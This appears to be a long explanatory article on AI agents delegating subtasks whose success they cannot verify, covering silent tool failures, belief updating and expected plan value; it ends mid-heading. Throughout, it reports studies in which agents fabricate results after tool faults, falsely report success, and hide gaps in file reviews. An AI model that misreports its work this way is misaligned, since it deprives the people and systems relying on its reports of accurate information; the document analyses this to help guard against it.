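# How AI agents should handle delegated subtasks whose success they cannot verify

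## What it means to delegate a task and not see the result

To delegate a task is to hand it to another party, together with the authority to carry it out. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. It delegates much of this work to tools such as search engines, databases and payment systems, to other agents, and occasionally to people. The *delegator* is the agent that hands over a subtask and bases its later steps on the result. The *delegate* is the tool, agent or person that carries out the subtask.

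When an agent delegates a task, it gets back a report, which may be wrong about whether the task is done. Often the agent has no other evidence, so it must decide how far to believe the report, whether to check the work itself, and whether to continue.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "delegation" more narrowly, for tasks above the level of a system subroutine, and includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. But a simple tool can fail unseen just as an agent can, so a delegator can face the same problem with tasks far too simple to meet that definition.

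In a tool call, the language model writes a structured request containing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The *harness*, the ordinary program code around the model, runs the request and puts the result into the model's input for the next step. The model has no direct access to a database or a bank, and only reads text about them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) points out that the model's answer can only be as good as the results it reads. When the delegate is another agent, the result is a report which that agent wrote, perhaps after a dozen tool calls that the delegator never saw.

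The order of steps in a plan matters because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier that has changed banks. The supplier's bank details must be updated before the agent sends the payment. Planning researchers call this dependency a causal link, in which the update is the producer and the payment is the consumer. When an agent delegates the producer and keeps the consumer, a failure in the delegated step causes harm in the step the agent carries out itself.

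### Loud and silent failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. The cause may be in the specification or in the work. If a request to add a new account names only a supplier group, and the group has three subsidiaries, a delegate may enter the account under the wrong subsidiary even though it followed its instructions exactly.

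A failure can meet that definition without anyone noticing it. Laprie classifies failures separately by detectability, as either signaled or unsignaled. The recent literature on agents mostly uses the terms loud and silent. A *loud failure* produces a visible sign, such as an error message or a timeout. A *silent failure* gives the delegator no sign, such as an error or a refusal, and often comes with a report of success.

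Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, placed a layer of code between six language models and their tools to inject a single fault into a trial. Three types of fault were loud: the tool timed out, disappeared from the list of available tools, or rejected the call because of an unknown argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter. In the fourth, quiet type, the call succeeded and returned a value of the right type and shape, but with a number changed by 20 to 60 percent, an item missing from a list, or a field replaced. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with a loud fault and 58.8 percent of trials with the quiet one.

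In Kraishan's quiet fault, the tool acted correctly on the environment and only the returned value was wrong. The reverse, where the reply looks correct but the environment has not changed, can be worse for a delegator. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, covers both missing functions and missing information. In these failures, the call appears to succeed, but part of what the tool should deliver is absent and neither the user nor the agent is notified. Most of the 91 failures in the audit arose in the tools' programming interfaces or in the wrapper code that connects them to the agent, and an agent that reads only the final reply cannot see either.

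An agent can also see a failure and not report it to the delegator. Suppose a database refuses the connection and the second agent, which has seen the error, invents the figure it was supposed to fetch. The delegator then receives a number that looks normal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) calls this fabrication, the assertion of a specific result that the agent never obtained, and contrasts it with a statement that the data are unavailable. Later steps can recover from that statement but not from an invented figure, because the figure gives no sign of the error.

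### When the outcome comes to light

How much a silent failure matters depends on when the delegator can find out, if it ever can.

Sometimes an agent can see the outcome immediately. A robot's gripper may occasionally drop things but always detect whether it is holding something. Similarly, a software agent can see the result of writing a file if the tool returns the file's current contents from disk.

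More often, the delegator can find out the outcome by taking another step, such as opening the supplier's record, running the test suite, or asking a third party. A step taken to find out whether an earlier step succeeded is a *check*, and it takes money or time or has side effects of its own. How difficult checking is varies enormously with the task. Tomašev and colleagues call this trait verifiability. They place mathematical proofs, which a program can check automatically, at one end of the range and open-ended research, where oversight takes expensive human labour, at the other.

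Some outcomes become clear only later. If the payment goes to a closed account, the supplier will complain about the unpaid invoice in a month or so. The delegator learns this without having to check, but only after the step that needed the information. How useful the information still is depends on whether the delegator can undo what it did in the meantime. The delegator can rewrite a draft email, but it can't easily reverse a financial trade or restore a deleted database.

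Sometimes an agent never learns whether a task it delegated succeeded. For example, it might ask another agent to search an archive for contracts with a certain clause and receive the answer "none found". If the second agent skipped half the archive, it is quite possible that no one will ever find out.

One subtask can fall under two of these headings. For example, the delegator may have to choose between making the effort to check the bank details today and waiting until next month, when checking them will take no effort.

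In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey first published in 1999, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) similarly sort planning problems by how much the agent can observe. In a fully observable problem, the agent knows the state of the world at every stage. In a non-observable one, it receives the same observation whatever happens, so it can only run a fixed sequence of actions and rely on its predictions. Partially observable problems cover everything between, including outcomes that an agent can observe with extra effort or after a delay. Boutilier and colleagues also explain that much early planning research could leave observation out because it assumed an agent that knows the starting state and predicts every effect perfectly, and therefore has nothing to learn from observing.

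### Effects, observations and belief

Drop that assumption and the planner needs a richer description of an action. Draper, Hanks and Weld (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering*, supplied one in a paper first presented in 1994. Their example is a robot that has to paint a widget, process it (ship it if it is sound, reject it if it is flawed) and notify its supervisor. Each action has a list of possible consequences, exactly one of which occurs. A consequence has a trigger, which is the condition under which it can happen, then a probability, a set of effects on the world, and an observation label, which is whatever the robot gets to see. Painting looks like this:

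| Trigger | Probability | Effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widget already processed | 1.0 | None | Same for all |
| Widget not yet processed | 0.95 | Widget painted, any blemish gone | Same for all |
| Widget not yet processed | 0.05 | None | Same for all |

All three consequences have the same label in the last column, so the robot learns only that it has executed the paint action, which it already knew. The planning operator therefore describes a silent failure, in which the widget stays unpainted one time in twenty and the robot sees exactly what it sees the other nineteen times.

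Draper and colleagues separate labels from effects so that a planner doesn't confuse a plan that makes something true with a plan that finds out whether it is true. Their inspect action changes nothing in the world and has two labels, *bad* and *ok*. A blemished widget is labeled *bad* 90 percent of the time and *ok* the other 10 percent, while an unblemished one is always labeled *ok*. A check gives a *false pass* when it accepts failed work and a *false alarm* when it rejects good work. Used as a check for blemishes, inspect can give false passes but not false alarms.

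If the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that the widget has a blemish, and the inspection gives the label *ok*, it should lower that probability. The label could be *ok* because the sensor missed a blemish, which has probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or because there is no blemish, which has probability 0.7. The probability of a blemish is now 0.03 / 0.73, or about 0.041. If the label had been *bad*, the robot could have been certain that the widget had a blemish.

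The general form of this reasoning is the partially observable Markov decision process, usually shortened to POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard account for AI. The world is in one of several states. Each action moves it to a new state with known probabilities and earns some reward or cost. The agent cannot see the state. It gets an observation, whose probability depends on the action and on the state that resulted. In place of the state, the agent keeps a *belief*: a probability for each state the world might be in. After action *a* and observation *o*, its new belief in state *s′* is

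b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads from *s* to *s′*. The sum over all the states the agent might have started from gives the prediction before any evidence comes in. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of the observation if the world is in *s′*. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation only makes the new beliefs add up to 1. For *paint*, every state produces the same observation, so O changes nothing and the belief stays at the prediction of 0.95. For *inspect*, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged, so any change comes from O.

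Kaelbling and colleagues consider a simpler kind of memory, in which the agent remembers only the most probable state, and find it inadequate in general because the agent loses track of its own uncertainty. Software agents can easily make this mistake. An agent that reads "done" and notes that the bank details are up to date has recorded a probable outcome as certain, and it will have no reason to check again when later steps rely on those notes.

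The formula also handles evidence that arrives late, including the fact that nothing has happened. In one of their examples, an agent is in a row of four cells and would recognise the third, the goal, if it were there. It begins with equal belief in the other three. Each attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, with walls at both ends. After two attempts to move east without seeing the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost cell has risen from 0.333 to 0.736. A month without a complaint from the supplier similarly raises the belief that the money arrived.

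### Plans that look and plans that do not

A *contingent plan* contains observation steps and branches that depend on what is observed. For the widget, Draper and colleagues' planner finds this plan: inspect it, paint it, ship it if the label was *ok* or reject it if the label was *bad*, then notify the supervisor. Inspection has to come first because paint hides the blemishes that would reveal a flaw. The plan succeeds with probability 0.9215. Without inspection, a plan with one coat of paint succeeds with probability 0.665, and more coats cannot raise this above 0.7 because the robot would still ship every flawed widget.

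This plan checks the widget but not whether the painting succeeded, and its last step, notifying the supervisor, doesn't depend on the paint. So in one case out of twenty, the robot sends the notice when the widget is unpainted. To the supervisor, the robot is a delegate whose report of completion contains no information about the paint job.

A *conformant plan* reaches its goal in every state thought possible, without observing anything. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) illustrates this with an old puzzle in which one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. Since there is no way to tell which package has the bomb, the plan is to dunk both. Cimatti and Roveri (2000) say such plans suit situations where gathering information during execution is impractical or impossible.

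The guarantee is fragile, though, because the agent cannot confine an action to the one state in which it is useful. Smith and Weld change the puzzle so that each dunk clogs the toilet, which prevents the next dunk, and no conformant plan exists. A delegator that wants to repeat every step for safety has the same problem, because it can normally enter the same bank details twice without harm but cannot safely send the payment twice.

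### When the action is another agent

*The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, examines plans in which each action is a call to a language-model agent. Such a call differs from an action with a known failure rate because the agent has discretion. The planner decides that someone should book a hotel, but the delegate picks its own sequence of smaller steps, often only after it has seen what its tools return. The planner could not list all the possible sequences in advance. The uncertainty therefore comes from the delegate's freedom to choose among outcomes as well as from chance and error.

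In Daneshi and colleagues' travel-booking demonstration, the booking agent had the traveller's budget, but the planner's model left it out. If the planned item cost too much, the agent booked a cheaper one of the same kind. This counted as success for the booking agent but contradicted the planner's later steps, which assumed the original item. The demonstration therefore needed a separate module to audit the state after every booking and replan where necessary. Daneshi and colleagues offer the demonstration as proof that the set-up can work, and say that it leaves the main difficulties open.

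A planner can account for some of this uncertainty mathematically. Boutilier and colleagues treat another agent's action as an event outside the planner's control, and show how to fold such events into the probabilities of the planner's own actions. A single number can then represent everything the delegate might do. That number is a rougher estimate than the 0.95 for paint, and there is little reason to expect it to stay the same when the wording of the request changes or a new model replaces the delegate.

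Delegation also changes the evidence. In the widget example, the sensor is separate from the brush, and Draper and colleagues assume that a failure of one does not affect errors in the other. There are no grounds for that assumption when a delegate reports on its own work. If the delegate misunderstood which supplier was meant, it will update the wrong record and then report success, so the same misunderstanding makes both the work and the report wrong. Open-ended prose is also hard to fit into the formula above, which requires a fixed list of possible observations with a known probability for each. The delegate may also benefit from a favourable report, which is a separate problem.

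The problem gets worse in a chain of delegation, because the middle agent's report rests on another report. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, so a delegator that carries on after reading "done" is trusting the agent that sent it, whether or not it evaluated that dependence at any step in its plan.

### The supplier's bank details

The supplier payment example, with some invented numbers, covers most of the decisions a delegator faces. An agent asks a second agent to update the supplier's bank details in the company's records, then makes the payment itself.

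| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of having the second agent update the details | 5 |
| Probability that an update reported as done was done | 0.8 |
| Cost of running the payment | 30 |
| Value of a correct payment | 100 |
| Damage from paying on the old details | 40 |

The unit is arbitrary. The second agent has reported "done", and the record holds either the new account or still the old one. The payment system will accept either account without an error. The 0.8 is the delegator's belief after reading the report, so it already excludes cases in which the second agent admits failure.

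The 30 is a *downstream cost*, the cost of a later step, which the delegator incurs whether or not the subtask succeeded. The 40 is *damage*, a further loss on top of the 30 from acting as if a failed subtask had succeeded, such as the work of recovering money sent to the wrong account. The delegator can make the payment immediately, check the record first at some cost, or *abstain*, which means declining to make the payment that depends on the unverified update.

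## Estimating how likely it is that work reported as done has failed

In the supplier example, the delegator reads "done" and believes with probability 0.8 that the record now holds the new account. It can calculate that figure from two others: the share of jobs that succeed, *p*, and the share of failed jobs that the delegate nevertheless reports as done, *s*. If the delegate reports every success, the probability that a "done" is true is

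p / (p + (1 − p)s)

Suppose the second agent has handled 12 similar updates. Eight succeeded and four failed, and the agent admitted two of the failures. The delegator therefore received ten reports of "done", eight of which were true, a share of 0.8. In the formula, p is 8/12 and s is 2/4.

Before reading any report, the delegator would have put the probability of success at 0.67, so "done" is fairly weak evidence here. It is informative only because the delegate admits some failures. Every "done" would be true if the delegate had admitted all four. If it had admitted none, all 12 reports would read "done" and the delegator's estimate would still be 0.67.

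Some agents never report failure. AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, and its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that two of the four agent designs in the benchmark's published results wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. For those designs s is 1, and the delegator learns nothing from the report.

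The formula also assumes that the delegate reports every success. This is often nearly true. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot manipulation, three agents correctly reported between 88.2 and 98.2 percent of their successes, and falsely claimed success in 15.0 to 34.2 percent of their failures. But *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes a model, InternVL3.5-38B, that reached the goal in 399 episodes and in 201 of them never reported it. Mostly it just kept moving around. If the delegate reports only a share *r* of its successes, the formula becomes

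pr / (pr + (1 − p)s)

If the agent in the supplier example had reported only four of its eight successes, four of its six "done" reports would be true, and the probability would be back at 0.67.

The value of s depends on whether the tool gives some sign of a failure, whether the delegate notices the sign, and whether the delegate reports it. If these steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each given the one before, the delegate admits 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 of its failures, or about half. So s can be the same as in the supplier example even when each step usually succeeds. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately.

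### When the tool gives no sign

A web service can return the same kind of response to a query it understood and to one it misunderstood. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, called a commercial people-search service four times, changing only the job title and the range of company sizes:

| Job title | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
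| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Not specified | 160,884 |

Every call returned HTTP 200, the web's code for a successful request, with no error message. The service uses the term "vp" and expects a comma in the range. When given "vice_president", it returned no records, as if companies of that size had no vice presidents. It must have ignored the range written with a hyphen, because that call returned exactly as many records as the call with no range. A delegate that makes only one of these calls has no other result to compare it with.

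Li and colleagues then tested what predicts a silent failure by making 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors, using values that a language model might plausibly write. The best predictor was whether the vendor had published a parameter's rules in the schema, a machine-readable description of the interface, or only in prose for human readers. A schema can, for example, list the permitted values. Excluding values that the service interpreted correctly, all 111 calls that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 calls that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently.

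Almost all of those 111 errors came from a validator that checked each call before it reached the vendor, and a validator can enforce only the rules in the schema. A delegator can therefore learn something about s by reading the schema before it delegates anything. Schemas usually contain few rules to enforce. Of 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public interface descriptions, only 15.2 percent had any rule that a program could check.

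The same team gave such services to twelve language models. One parameter took the name of a department, and its description mentioned only one of at least eighteen accepted terms. All 88 attempts to use it failed silently. When Li and colleagues listed the accepted terms in the schema, none of 89 attempts did. In 94 runs that ended with no records, the models tried another value 11 times and never recovered a result. In 41 percent of these runs they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12 percent they invented a figure.

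Li and colleagues chose cheap, read-only services that they could reach through Monid, a company with which they disclose an affiliation. Because this is not a random sample, the results are better evidence about which interfaces fail silently than about how often services in general do so.

Most of the 91 silent failures in the audit in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* also involved tools that gave no sign of a problem, and only a few arose because the agent misread good data. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely a peptide is to be active against microbes, but the programming interface omits this. An agent that uses the interface gets a valid record with no hint that anything is missing.

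The 91 failures came from 198 test cases, a rate of 46 percent. But the auditors wrote the tests to reproduce limitations they already suspected from the tools' documentation, and they warn that the proportions are not representative.

### When the delegate misses the sign

A careful reader can sometimes tell from the content of a result that something is wrong. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) tested this with a broken calculator. It gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator answer that had a changed digit, the wrong magnitude or a flipped sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47 percent lower than their best without a calculator. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped a good deal. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 percent.

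Those models are now old, and a single sum is very different from the work agents do today. Kraishan studied the problem in 1,920 trials across 24 multi-step tasks. Agents detected 91.3 percent of loud faults and 58.8 percent of plausible wrong values, but they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had succeeded. Their real ability to spot a wrong value is therefore weaker than 58.8 percent suggests, because they would have reported some of those problems even if the value had been correct.

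A delegator can use these figures to calculate how far to raise its estimate that the work succeeded when the delegate mentions no problem. The delegate mentions none in 73.2 percent of good calls, so r is 0.732. If the possible failures are plausible wrong values, s is 0.412, and a delegator that starts with an estimate of 0.67 should raise it only to 0.78. If the only possible failures were explicit errors, s would be 0.087 and the delegator could raise its estimate to 0.94. Kraishan judged detection from what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counts as having missed it. This measure suits a delegator, which has only the text to judge from.

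A warning like the one that worked for Sun and colleagues did not help in Kraishan's test. He told two models from one family to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and their detection of plausible wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. He suggests that judging a single output on request may be easier than noticing an anomaly in the middle of a task. One instruction tried on two closely related models is not conclusive evidence, but a delegator should not assume that such an instruction has lowered s.

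More recent models can still trust a success code without checking the result. In one task from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent must return an item bought on Amazon, but the experimenters forge the HTTP 200 response to its request. Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the task finished without checking the order status, which would have revealed the failure.

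*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Depending on the agent, 6 to 26 percent of these runs ended in a confident fabrication. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent missed the fault, added up those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was 48,750.

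The paper calls this *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees them, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on them. Where a persistent fault kept producing a visible failure, agents that repeated the call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried at most once. This suggests that repeated failure does not drive agents to fabricate. When the data were partial or malformed, the agents hardly ever repeated the call.

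A further experiment kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated values in 35.2 percent of runs when it returned misleading partial data, 19.8 percent when it returned an empty result, and 16.0 percent when it returned a plain statement that the data were unavailable. Telling the agents not to make up values reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3 to 13.7 percent, but not when the data were partial. This makes sense, since an agent that has not noticed that data are missing does not think it is making anything up.

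It is unclear whether more reasoning makes agents' reports more reliable. In one experiment, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent when agents' step-by-step reasoning was removed. But the reasoning models Kraishan tested noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. Advani found the highest rate of false success in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. These results come from different comparisons, so they don't directly contradict one another, but they give a delegator little reason to trust a report of success more because it comes from a reasoning model.

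### When the delegate leaves the failure out

"Permission denied" is an unmistakable sign of failure, yet 15.3 percent of the runs with that fault in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* ended in a fabrication. The study grades only the final answer, so its overall fabrication rate combines runs in which the agent missed a sign of failure with runs in which it noticed the sign but left it out of its answer.

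*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) comes closer to isolating the accuracy of the report. The researchers asked agents built on 12 recent models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service before its release, and to describe how they had scoped the review. All the tools worked, and the files were short enough for each model to take in. The researchers then compared each agent's final response with the record of what it had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

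The agents did not cover all the files in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the response either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Information about the gap was in the agent's own record, although the experiment cannot show whether the agent took it into account. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted by the researchers at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered everything.

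Advani compared what agents told customers with what had happened in the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations without injected faults. The agents claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, but only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks. Advani hypothesizes that the telecom rate may be lower because the simulated customer could also verify the state of the system, but telecom was the only domain where this was possible, and it had just 15 false successes. The rate varied by model from 13 to 79 percent of failures.

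The closest thing to a rate measured in real work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), by Yang, He and colleagues. They sampled 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24 percent). In one example, an agent said that its fix ensured that certain database tables existed. It had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the developer found out only by restarting the server.

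A long report may contain one wrong explanation even though the job is finished, and a claim that the records do not support may still be true. A delegator therefore cannot subtract 37 percent from 100 to get the probability that work reported as done is finished.

### From published rates to a working estimate

Three of these studies publish enough counts to use the formula. The probabilities below assume that the delegate reports all of its successes. For the file reviews, they also count any response that does not admit a gap as "done".

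| Task and delegate | Source | p | s | Probability that "done" is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, 8 model families | Advani | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Retail service, 8 model families | Advani | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Telecom service, 8 model families | Advani | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.996 |
| Faulty tools, DeepSeek-V4 | *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Faulty tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 | *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
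| Faulty tools, Llama-3.1-8B | *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| File review, 12 models | Smyth and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded about equally often, but Haiku fabricated an answer in half of its failures and DeepSeek in about a sixth, so a "done" from DeepSeek is much stronger evidence of success. Llama-3.1-8B had a lower s than Haiku, but its "done" was still less believable because it so rarely succeeded. The airline and retail figures depend somewhat on how you count ambiguous closing messages. Counting them all as "done" lowers the airline figure from 0.89 to 0.85.

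The rows for faulty tools do not apply directly to a deployed agent. The experimenters planned a fault for every run, so p is the success rate when a fault is planned and does not measure how often tools fail. If Haiku met such faults in only 5 percent of its jobs and succeeded at all the others, the probability that its "done" was true would be 0.99 instead of 0.77. The same warning applies to the browser experiments, where 54 to 85 percent of the runs that text-based agents declared finished had failed. The experimenters had interfered with the website in all of those runs.

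An estimate of s carries over to deployment somewhat better, because s concerns only the failures, but it still depends on which failures occur. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, s was 0.63 when a tool returned partial data and 0.16 when it denied permission, so an average over nine types of fault depends on how often the experimenters chose each one. Li and colleagues criticise research on agent robustness for injecting faults in proportions that nobody has measured in real services.

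In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a detector flagged about 46 percent of injected faults modelled on real incidents, but only 0.80 percent of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools. The true failure rate of those tools could be higher than 0.80 percent, because the detector misses most errors inside plausible text. It could also be lower, because the detector flagged 1.39 percent of artificial workflows that contained no fault, so false alarms alone could account for the 0.80 percent.

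Difficulty can also change s. In AppWorld, among failed runs in which the agent wrote an explicit status, 88.2 percent claimed success on the easiest tasks and 70.1 percent on the hardest. An easy job is more likely to succeed, but if it fails, the delegate may be less likely to admit it.

A delegator's best source is therefore its own records, if they cover the same delegate, tools and kind of task. It needs to find out what happened in a sample of past jobs and count how many of the "done" reports were true. A dozen jobs will not give a precise estimate. If eight out of ten "done" reports were true, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. The sample should also be random, because a delegator that investigates only suspicious-looking reports will count most silent failures as successes, and so overestimate p and underestimate s.

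## Counting the costs that follow an unnoticed failure

A delegator that knows how much to trust a report that a subtask is done still has to decide whether its plan is worth carrying out. Boutilier and colleagues describe the aim of decision-theoretic planning as finding courses of action with high expected utility, which may not be the ones guaranteed to reach a goal. So a plan that relies on work that may have failed can still be good if its *expected plan value* is high enough. This is the average of benefits minus costs over the plan's possible outcomes.

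Poole (1996), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, gives an exact definition for plans that can branch on what the agent observes. A possible world is one complete way in which all the uncertain events might turn out. The value of a plan P is

value(P) = Σ Pr(w) × u(w, P)

where the sum runs over every possible world *w*, Pr(w) is the probability of that world, and u(w, P) is what the plan yields in it, with all costs subtracted.

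In Poole's framework, an agent can attempt any action at any time, even if the conditions for its success don't hold, because the agent may not know whether they hold. Its plan can branch only on what it senses, so if a step fails and the agent senses what it would have sensed after a success, it continues as if the step had succeeded.

Poole's example is a robot that has to find a key and enter a laboratory. The robot starts with resources worth 200 and gains 1,000 if it gets in, but each time it passes the stairs it has a 10 percent chance of falling and losing 1,000. If all goes well, it gets in with 90 left, for a yield of 1,090. If it falls on the first trip, which uses 10, the yield is −810. Poole deducts nothing further after the fall. This makes sense for a fallen robot, but a delegator whose subtask has silently failed can still spend money and has no reason to stop.

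### Two values for one plan

In the supplier example, suppose first that the delegator can see immediately whether the record holds the new account, and stops if the record doesn't. Then suppose it can't see this, because the second agent reports "done" whatever happens. In both cases, the update either succeeds, with probability 0.8, or fails, with probability 0.2.

| World | Probability | Yield if failure is seen | Yield if failure is silent |
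|---|---|---|---|
| The record holds the new account | 0.8 | 100 − 5 − 30 = 65 | 100 − 5 − 30 = 65 |
| The record holds the old account | 0.2 | −5 | −5 − 30 − 40 = −75 |
| Weighted average | | 51 | 37 |

The same averages can be written another way:

Failure seen: −5 + 0.8 × (100 − 30) = 51

Failure silent: −5 − 30 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 37

In the first line, the delegator pays the 30 only after a successful update, and in the second it always pays. The gap of 14 is 0.2 × (30 + 40), because in one case out of five the delegator spends 30 on a useless payment and then loses another 40 through the damage.

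More generally, let the subtask cost *c* and succeed with probability *p*, and let the later step cost *k*, the goal be worth *G*, and the damage be *D*. The gap is then (1 − *p*)(*k* + *D*). Neither *c* nor *G* appears in it, because the delegator incurs *c* either way and misses the goal after a failure whether or not it notices the failure. The gap comes from the later step, which the delegator still takes when it doesn't notice the failure.

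The plan is worth 51 if the delegator gives up when it sees a failure. If it can instead ask for the update once more, with the same chance of success, the plan is worth 51 + 0.2 × 51 = 61.2. Silence then lowers the plan's value by 24.2 instead of 14, because the delegator also loses the chance to try again.

### When the wrong formula picks the wrong plan

Suppose the delegator could also update the bank details itself. This would cost 20 instead of 5, but it would succeed with probability 0.95, and the delegator would see any failure. This plan is worth −20 + 0.95 × (100 − 30) = 46.5.

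A delegator that values delegation at 51 will choose it over the alternative, which is worth 46.5. If the second agent's failures are silent, delegation is really worth 37, so the delegator has chosen a plan that is worse by 9.5. Delegating would be a mistake even if the silent failures did no damage, because it would still be worth only 45.

Most delegates admit some of their failures. If *s* is again the share of failures that the delegate reports as done, and the delegator stops whenever the delegate admits one, the value is

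−c + p(G − k) − (1 − p)s(k + D)

Delegating is worth 51 when s is 0 and 37 when s is 1. If the other numbers stay the same, doing the update oneself becomes the better plan once s exceeds about 0.32. In the faulty-tool experiments described earlier, s was 0.17 for DeepSeek-V4 and 0.51 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Delegating to an agent that succeeds with probability 0.8 would therefore be the better plan if it hid failures at DeepSeek's rate (48.6), but not at Haiku's (43.9).

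The p in this formula is the delegate's success rate before it reports anything. If the second agent has the record of 12 updates used earlier, p is 0.67 and s is 0.5, so delegating is worth only 30. If the agent then reports "done", the delegator's estimate of the probability that the task succeeded rises to 0.8, and going ahead with the payment is worth −30 + 80 − 8 = 42. This sum leaves out the 5 because it has already been spent.

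### Longer plans

Suppose a plan has *n* steps. Step *i* costs cᵢ and succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The goal is worth G if every step succeeds and nothing otherwise. Let Rᵢ be the probability that all the steps before step *i* succeeded, so R₁ = 1, R₂ = p₁ and R₃ = p₁p₂. Let A be the probability that all *n* steps succeed.

Failure seen: A × G − Σ Rᵢcᵢ

Failure silent: A × G − Σ cᵢ − (1 − A) × D

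Suppose there are five steps, each costing 10 and succeeding with probability 0.9, and the goal is worth 100. All five succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.590, so the expected benefit is 59.0 in both cases and only the costs differ.

| Step | Chance that all earlier steps succeeded | Expected cost if failure is seen | Cost if failure is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 10.00 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 9.00 | 10 |
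| 3 | 0.810 | 8.10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 7.29 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 6.56 | 10 |
| Total | | 40.95 | 50 |

The plan is worth 18.1 if the agent sees each failure and stops, and 9.0 if the failures are silent. If finishing a plan that contains a failure also causes damage of 20, the value with silent failures falls to 0.9. Once the damage exceeds about 22, the agent does better by not starting.

These figures assume that the steps fail independently. If one misunderstanding in the instructions instead spoils all five steps together, with probability 0.1, each step still succeeds nine times out of ten, but the plan is worth 44 if the agent sees the failure at the first step and 40 if it never does. The plan is worth much more than when steps fail independently, because the failures are concentrated in a few bad runs. Not noticing the failure lowers the plan's value by 4, less than half the loss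 in the independent case.

Research on collaborative planning arrived at the formula for silent failure, but without the term for damage. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) allowed an agent to contract out part of its plan, as when someone servicing a car pays another person to change the oil. But its formal model treats an agent as either able or unable to perform an action. *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) added probabilities. For a task that succeeds only if every part does, it multiplies the parts' probabilities of success, adds up the full cost of every part, and subtracts expected cost from expected utility.

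For the supplier payment, this method gives 0.8 × 100 − (5 + 30) = 45. Adding the costs in full suits Kamar and colleagues' running example, a dinner for which Alice makes the main course and Bob makes the appetizer at the same time. They do not present the method as a way to handle silent failures. When steps are done in sequence, it undervalues a plan whose failures the agent can see, which is worth 51 here, and overvalues a plan whose failures are silent and do damage.

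### Whether to do the risky steps first

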